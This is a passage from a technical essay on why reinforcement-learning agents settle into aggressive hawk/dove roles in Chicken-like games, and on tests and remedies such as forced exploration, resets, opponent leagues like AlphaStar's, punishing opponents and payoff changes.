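Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied networks of strictly competitive games, in which the players' payoffs, after suitable scaling, always add up to zero. If every player keeps exploring at some positive rate, softmax learners have only one resting point and reach it from any interior start, so early wins can't cause lasting lock-in, at least in the averaged equations. This result doesn't apply to Chicken, because two doves earn 6 between them and two hawks earn nothing.

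### What this means for Chicken

Chicken becomes a coordination game if we relabel one player's actions. Suppose hawk is A's first action and B's second, while dove is A's second and B's first. Both players then choose their first action when A plays hawk and B plays dove, and their second when the roles are reversed. Each player prefers the outcome in which it plays hawk.

The theorem doesn't cover Chicken, so it doesn't show that Chicken behaves like Battle of the Sexes. It assumes that the two probabilities in the mixed equilibrium don't add up to 1, but in Chicken both are one half. It doesn't cover any other symmetric Hawk-Dove game either, because if each player is a hawk with probability p in the mixed equilibrium, renaming one player's actions gives p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.

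Leonardos and Piliouras refer readers to Kianercy and Galstyan for this case. There, with equal temperatures, the roles fade smoothly as the temperature rises until the two agents behave alike, whereas stag hunting vanishes in a sudden jump. Neither arrangement is risk-dominant, so the payoffs don't determine which agent becomes the hawk when the temperature falls again.

A slight difference between the agents would determine which one becomes the hawk. If A earned 4.2 instead of 4 for playing hawk against a dove, then in the averaged equations slow heating and cooling would always end with A as the hawk, even if B had been the hawk before. Repeated heating and cooling can therefore reveal a built-in advantage, much as resetting both agents can.

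#### Heating one agent or both

The roles disappear once the product of the two temperatures passes the threshold of 1/4. If B stays at a temperature of 0.1, A's temperature has to pass 2.5. The softmax equations give these resting points along the way:

| A's temperature | A's hawk share | B's hawk share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 1% |
| 2 | 59% | 15% |
| 2.4 | 53% | 33% |
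| above 2.5 | 50% | 50% |

At a temperature of 2.5, play is close to random, and A would play hawk only 60% of the time even against an opponent that always yields. The middle rows could mislead a researcher who looks only at A. At a temperature of 1, A seems much less aggressive, but B still yields almost every time, and A will return to hawk once the temperature falls.

If both agents explore, each temperature only has to exceed 0.5. At 0.5, an agent still plays hawk 88% of the time against an opponent that always yields. Joint exploration also works faster. With a learning rate of 0.01 and both temperatures at 1, A's lead halves about every 140 rounds. With A's temperature at 3 and B's at 0.1, the last part of the lead takes about 800 rounds to halve.

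Exploration has to last long enough for luck to outweigh what is left of the lead. In the averaged equations, A's lead shrinks but never quite disappears, so A always becomes the hawk again after cooling. With the luck of individual rounds included, the roles can swap. A rough estimate of the chance assumes that each agent updates both action values after every round, using its opponent's actual move. Starting from settled roles, both agents play at a temperature of 1 for a time and then return to 0.1:

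| Rounds at a temperature of 1 | A's hawk share just before cooling | Chance that B becomes the hawk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | Almost none |
| 500 | 52% | Roughly 15% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | Nearly 50% |

In every row, one agent ends up as the hawk. Joint exploration can erase the effect of the early wins, but it doesn't end aggression in Chicken, because two low-temperature learners will settle into roles again. Reducing aggression, rather than giving the agents an equal chance at each role, requires keeping both temperatures above the threshold.

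#### When the order of cooling matters

With the payoffs used here, hawk and dove earn the same against a random opponent, so cooling one agent before the other gives neither an obvious advantage. Harsher fights favour dove. In Chicken Coop, the game that Rachum and colleagues used, hawk loses an average of 2.5 points per round against an opponent that plays hawk half the time, while dove loses only 1. An agent that cools first, while its opponent still acts at random, should therefore learn dove. The other agent should then learn hawk as it cools, because hawk earns more against a dove.

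Forcing only the hawk to explore in Chicken Coop should have no lasting effect, because yielding is still the dove's better choice against an opponent that plays hawk half the time. Forcing only the dove to act at random for long enough should swap the roles, because the hawk would learn to yield and the dove would then discover that playing hawk succeeds. These predictions come from the payoffs for a single pair, and nobody seems to have tested them on trained networks. They suggest that researchers should record each agent's exploration schedule separately, since a difference of a few hundred rounds could decide which agent becomes the hawk.

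### The price of exploring

In the last row of the swap table, A earns about 1,900 points less over the 1,000 hot rounds than it would have as a settled hawk. B earns about 900 more than it would have as a dove, so the pair loses about 1,000 points. Two hawks meet in about a quarter of the rounds, up from almost none.

In Chicken, agents in those clashes only miss out on the reward, but in Chicken Coop each hawk loses 10 points. If both agents there play at random, each loses an average of 1.75 points per round, whereas a settled hawk gains 5 and a settled dove loses 2. The exploration is meant to correct the effects of earlier luck, but unlucky clashes during it can also turn an agent into a dove through the hot stove effect.

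Agents with a large replay buffer may need to explore for much longer. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, 99% of the rounds in a buffer of 100,000 would still be ones in which B yielded. The agents would have to explore for tens of thousands of rounds, or the researcher would have to clear both buffers before exploration begins.

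## Checking for relapse, and changing opponents or payoffs

A treated hawk may play dove for a few hundred rounds and then go back to hawk. To tell whether the change lasts, the researcher needs untreated copies for comparison, a follow-up long enough for the old roles to form again, and opponents that A didn't meet during treatment. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for aggressive agents, so the design below is a proposal.

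### Four treatments from the same starting points

The researcher trains 20 pairs of agents on 20 seeds until the roles settle, then saves their networks, optimizers and buffers. Each saved pair continues in four copies, one with no treatment, one with a reset, one with forced exploration, and one with both. The four copies share a history, so a luckier start can't explain why one of them ends differently. They should also get the same number of rounds and updates, because extra training alone might change A.

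The untreated copies are needed because roles can change without any treatment, as they did in Rachum and colleagues' trials with higher learning rates. Suppose the former hawk keeps its role in all 20 untreated pairs but in only 11 of the reset pairs. The two conditions then differ in nine seeds, all in the same direction. If the reset had no effect, nine differences would all be in the same direction about once in 256 experiments.

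When the researcher treats only A, the pattern across the four copies helps to identify the cause:

| No treatment | Reset only | Exploration only | Both | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | Hawk | Dove | A's network couldn't learn from its data |
| Hawk | Hawk | Dove | Dove | A had stopped trying dove |
| Hawk | Hawk | Hawk | Dove | A had both problems |
| Hawk | Hawk | Hawk | Hawk | Hawk is A's best reply, or the treatments were too weak |

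In the third row, a reset alone fails because the new network has no dove rounds to learn from, and exploration alone fails because the old network can't use the dove rounds it collects. The first row is less clear for policy-gradient agents, since resetting them also makes them explore.

### When to measure, and against whom

Measurements are valid only after exploration has returned to its normal level. At an epsilon of 0.5, an agent that still prefers hawk plays dove in a quarter of its rounds, which could be mistaken for improvement.

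The agents then need enough time to relapse. Suppose a treatment has almost erased A's lead, leaving hawk shares of 50.1% and 49.9%, and both temperatures are returned to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, the averaged softmax equations give shares of only about 55% and 45% after 400 rounds. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly report a cure, because the old roles return by round 680.

A sensible minimum for the follow-up is the time the aggression first took to form. In the apple commons, tagging began to rise only after well over 1,000 episodes, so a follow-up of 500 episodes there would prove little. For agents with a replay buffer, the follow-up should also last until the buffer has discarded every round from the treatment. Until then, the dove rounds forced by the researcher can keep A's estimate of dove's value high.

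The final tests should use copies of the treated agents, so that one test doesn't affect the next. Three kinds of opponent are useful:

- **Old opponents**, frozen before the treatment. If these always yield, hawk is A's best reply to them, so playing hawk here isn't evidence of a relapse.
- **Naive opponents** that learn. Roles should form afresh, with A as the hawk in about half the runs if the agents are equal.
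- **Unfamiliar opponents**, such as settled hawks and doves from other seeds. An unfamiliar hawk shows how quickly A gives up aggression that no longer pays.

The averaged equations give a benchmark for that speed. With the temperature and learning rate above, an agent that has settled on hawk and meets an opponent that always plays hawk will play hawk less than half the time after about 70 rounds. A real agent may be slower because it rarely updates its estimate of dove, so the test should also include a fresh agent with the same settings. If the treated agent needs 5,000 rounds and the fresh one needs 200, the treatment has not fully repaired the agent.

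### Four ways a run can end

The hawk shares of both agents, together with the share of rounds in which both played hawk, separate the main outcomes:

| Outcome | Former hawk's share | Former dove's share | Rounds with two hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression gone | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Same hawk back | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Roles swapped | Near 0% | Near 100% | Near 0% |
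| Both fighting | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

If the researcher watched only the former hawk, a swap would look like a cure.

Two agents that keep fighting earn nothing, and either would gain a point per round by switching to dove. If they are still fighting long after exploration has returned to normal, both probably have a fault in their learning or have stopped trying dove.

Lasting peace is also suspicious in plain Chicken, because either agent would gain a point by switching to hawk. The agents may have stopped trying hawk, or they may remember earlier rounds and punish aggression. Playing a few scripted hawk rounds against each agent should show which explanation is right.

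Pairs in which each agent plays hawk in about half the rounds fit none of the four rows. Both agents play hawk in the same round about a quarter of the time if they choose at random, and never if they take turns.

### Counting the returns

Suppose the two agents are equal and the treatment removes every trace of their old roles. The former hawk then has an even chance of becoming the hawk again in each seed. Over 20 seeds the probabilities are:

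| Times the former hawk returns | Probability if roles are drawn afresh |
|---|---|
| 15 or more | 2% |
| 6 to 14 | 96% |
| 5 or fewer | 2% |

So 15 or more returns suggest that something survived the treatment, possibly part of A's network, old rounds in a buffer, or B's habit of yielding. A built-in advantage could also explain them, but the original runs can help rule it out. If A and B were each the hawk in about half the seeds before treatment, neither had a large advantage across all the seeds. Five or fewer returns would mean that the treatment favoured the former dove, as might happen if only the hawk lost its buffer.

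Erasing history would produce ten returns out of 20 runs. But every one of those runs still has a hawk, so the treatment hasn't reduced aggression.

Ten returns out of 20 also don't prove that the history's effect has gone completely, because they are compatible with a true return rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the former hawk's true return rate is 75%, an experiment with 20 seeds reaches the cut-off of 15 returns only 62% of the time. An experiment with 50 seeds and a cut-off of 33 would reach it 94% of the time. Runs that end without a hawk need to be counted separately, and the cut-off depends on how many runs remain. With 16 runs left, the cut-off would be 13, because 12 or more returns happen by chance nearly 4% of the time.

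### A changing pool of opponents

If A keeps returning to the same hawk policy because that policy is well rewarded, treating its network again is pointless. The researcher has to change A's opponents or the payoffs for its actions.

The best-known example of the first approach is AlphaStar, a program that learned to play StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes how the agents first imitated human games and then trained for 14 days in a league. New competitors branched off from existing ones, while frozen copies of the originals stayed in the league as opponents.

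Early in training, the agents favoured very quick rushes, attacks launched before the opponent has built up its defences. They later discarded these risky attacks for other strategies, such as building extra workers for a stronger economy. DeepMind attributes such changes to new strategies that could defeat the earlier ones.

The later system had a more elaborate league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe twelve learning agents that produced almost 900 frozen players over 44 days:

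| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | Reset to its starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself and past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents | Each time it adds a frozen copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | With 25% probability each time it adds a copy |

Vinyals and colleagues reset the opponents, while the main agents kept what they had learned. A main exploiter added a copy of itself to the pool of opponents once it beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit. It then restarted from weights trained to imitate human players, so it could still play competently and could find a different weakness in the main agents.

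Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play, 15% against past exploiters and older main players they could no longer beat, and 50% against past players, with harder ones chosen more often. In this last group, if an agent beats a past player with probability w, that player's weight is (1 − w)ᵖ, where the designer chooses p. With p = 2 and three past players that the agent beats 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, it meets them in about 1%, 20% and 80% of these games. An agent that beats most players but loses badly to a few therefore keeps meeting those few, which pushes it to change its strategy.

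In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the pool contributed. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games. In a separate comparison, they measured forgetting by an agent's worst win rate against its past versions. This was 46% with self-play alone and 71% with a mixture of self-play and past opponents. Training against a uniform mixture of past opponents also prevented most of the forgetting, with a worst win rate of 69%, but the agents were much weaker, rated 1,143 compared with 1,519 for self-play.

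The fading rushes show that early success with an aggressive strategy doesn't have to lock a whole league into it for the rest of training. But the rushes faded because opponents learned to counter them, and learners without any primacy bias would have dropped them for the same reason. The account doesn't show what would have happened if rushing had kept winning.

StarCraft also differs from Chicken in that one player's win is the other's loss, so an opponent gains by learning to stop a rush. In Chicken, B loses a point each time it resists a hawk, so the pressure that removed the rushes in StarCraft favours yielding.

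DeepMind's account also gives no figures for how often the agents rushed, and it describes the league as a whole. Agents that rushed may have stopped, or newer agents may have replaced them. In a second post that October, DeepMind describes a "vicious cycle" in which an agent abandons a valid strategy, gets no better at it, and so finds it less and less effective. Imitating human games also helped, by keeping such strategies available. Without any human data, the main agents' rating in the smaller experiments was only 149.

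A researcher could build a similar pool for Chicken from frozen agents trained on other seeds. If A can't tell its opponents apart, it should learn to play dove once they play hawk in more than half of the pool's rounds. Choosing the hardest opponents more often, as in the league, would select mostly hawks. A might then learn to yield to everyone, which would make it easy to exploit. If A can tell opponents apart, it should learn to yield to the hawks but keep playing hawk against the doves, because attacking an opponent that yields still earns as much reward as before.

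### Opponents that punish and forgive

An opponent with a memory can make that aggression unprofitable. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduces one called amTFT. It extends tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Training produces two policies, one that maximizes the players' combined reward and one that is selfish. During play, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. Once that total passes a threshold, amTFT switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to the cooperative policy.

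Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it in Coins, a game on a small grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. They also changed the rewards in the video game Pong in the same way, so that scoring earns 1 and costs the other player 2. The table shows how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by always playing selfishly:

| Opponent's strategy | Coins | Modified Pong |
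|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −41 | −14 |
| Always selfish | −58 | −19 |
| amTFT | +33 | +2.5 |

Selfish play earned more reward than cooperation against both fixed strategies, always cooperating and always acting selfishly. Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new, selfish learners against each kind of opponent in Coins. The learners exploited the cooperators, became just as greedy against the selfish agents, and learned to cooperate with amTFT.

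This is good evidence that a punishing partner can prevent aggression, though only for new learners in one game. Nobody tested whether amTFT can change an agent that has already settled into aggression, which is what a remedy would have to do.

The same idea should work in Chicken. Suppose B starts with dove and then repeats A's previous move. A earns 3 per round by always playing dove. Always playing hawk earns 4 once and then nothing, and switching between hawk and dove every round averages 2.5. If A plays hawk once, it gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so always playing dove is A's best policy if A values a point in the next round at more than half a point now.

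A also has to observe the previous round to learn the connection. B has to be scripted or frozen at first, because if B can learn, it may go back to yielding before A has changed.

### Changing what aggression earns

*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) works through the standard Hawk-Dove model for a single large population, in which a larger penalty for fighting lowers the share of hawks but never to zero. If the prize is worth V and the penalty is C, with C larger than V, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C. With a prize of 4, raising the penalty from 8 to 40 lowers the share from 50% to 10%.

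Two separate learners don't get even this benefit, because a fight penalty applies only when both agents play hawk, which a settled hawk and dove almost never do. Playing hawk against a dove still earns A one point more than playing dove, however much two hawks would lose. Heavy penalties for clashes didn't stop roles from forming in Chicken Coop, or in Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid crossing, where a collision also ended the episode.

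A higher penalty can even make the roles harder to remove. If two hawks each lose 8 points in the opening example, instead of earning nothing, hawk's advantage for A becomes 1 − 10y, where y is B's hawk share. Solving the softmax equations with this payoff gives a critical temperature of about 2, up from 0.5, so the agents would have to explore far more to lose their roles.

Penalizing every hawk move works better, because the penalty still affects an agent that has settled on hawk. In the opening example, a penalty of 0.5 changes little, since hawk still earns 3.5 against a dove. With any penalty above 1, dove earns more than hawk against either action. Mutual dove is then stable, and healthy learners should reach it from any start. Rachum and colleagues suggest penalizing dominance in Chicken Coop, but they haven't tested it.

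In Gathering, the equivalent would be a penalty for each shot. The right size is harder to find there because the value of a hit depends on how many apples the rival would have eaten. The penalty also has to stay in place, since restoring the original payoffs should bring the roles back.

Language models that write programs for such games may respond to information about aggression even when aggression carries no penalty. In Gallego's experiments, the model was always told to maximize reward, but its feedback was either the average reward alone or the reward together with measures of peace, equality and sustainability. In Gathering, the programs with elaborate combat routines came from reward-only feedback, and those that divided up the territory and never fired came from the feedback with the added measures.

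The effect on results was modest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, average equality rose from 0.72 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal, while with Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.97 either way. There were only three runs of each kind, and because the agents shared a program, none could gain by exploiting the others.

### A rule for taking turns

Taking turns as hawk and dove shares the reward equally but doesn't reduce aggression, since one agent plays hawk in every round.

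Simple learners rarely discover how to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners in a game where two to ten agents race for one prize. A lone winner gets the full reward, several winners each get a reduced share, and if everyone arrives together nobody gets anything. On one measure of alternation, the trained agents scored 34% to 74% below agents that acted at random, yet their rewards often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of fairness.

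Equal totals therefore don't show that agents take turns. The researcher has to check the order of the rounds and compare it with random play.

Agents built on language models do not seem to alternate much either. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied pairs that negotiated over repeated rounds. The agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next 16.3% of the time, and pairs kept alternating for four rounds in only 2.2% of cases. If a coin toss had decided which agent got the higher reward each round, these figures would have been 50% and 12.5%, or somewhat lower if some rounds were ties.

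Once turn-taking exists, it can sustain itself. *MAD Chairs* (2025) compares it with a caste norm, under which the same players keep winning. Among turn-takers, the players owed the most win next, so a player who defects gives up future wins. But defecting from a caste norm also puts a player at a disadvantage when the others follow it. One agent can't move a group from castes to turns by changing its own behaviour.

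An outside rule can make results fairer. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) add a mediator, a separate learner that decides which agent moves first in each round. The mediator tracks past rewards and learns to maximize the lowest total. They report fairer results than their baselines in several environments. They prefer this to strict alternation because the last leader in an episode with a known end has no incentive to be fair, which removes the incentive for the agents before it.

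In Chicken, an agent that moves first should choose hawk, because an opponent that maximizes only its current-round payoff will then choose dove. If a mediator alternated which agent moved first, the agents would therefore take turns playing hawk, but every round would still have one hawk.

A simpler version is a signal that both agents can see, like a traffic light that gives A the right of way in odd rounds and B in even ones. Playing hawk on green and dove on red is stable because an agent that played hawk on red would earn 0 instead of 1, and one that played dove on green would earn 3 instead of 4.

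But A can also ignore the light and keep playing hawk, and as long as it does, B's best reply is still to yield in every round. A researcher who adds the light to a settled pair should therefore expect no change at first. The light is more likely to change their behavior if the researcher introduces it while resetting both agents and emptying their buffers, or while raising both agents' temperatures above the critical value, so that they can observe the light as they choose new roles.
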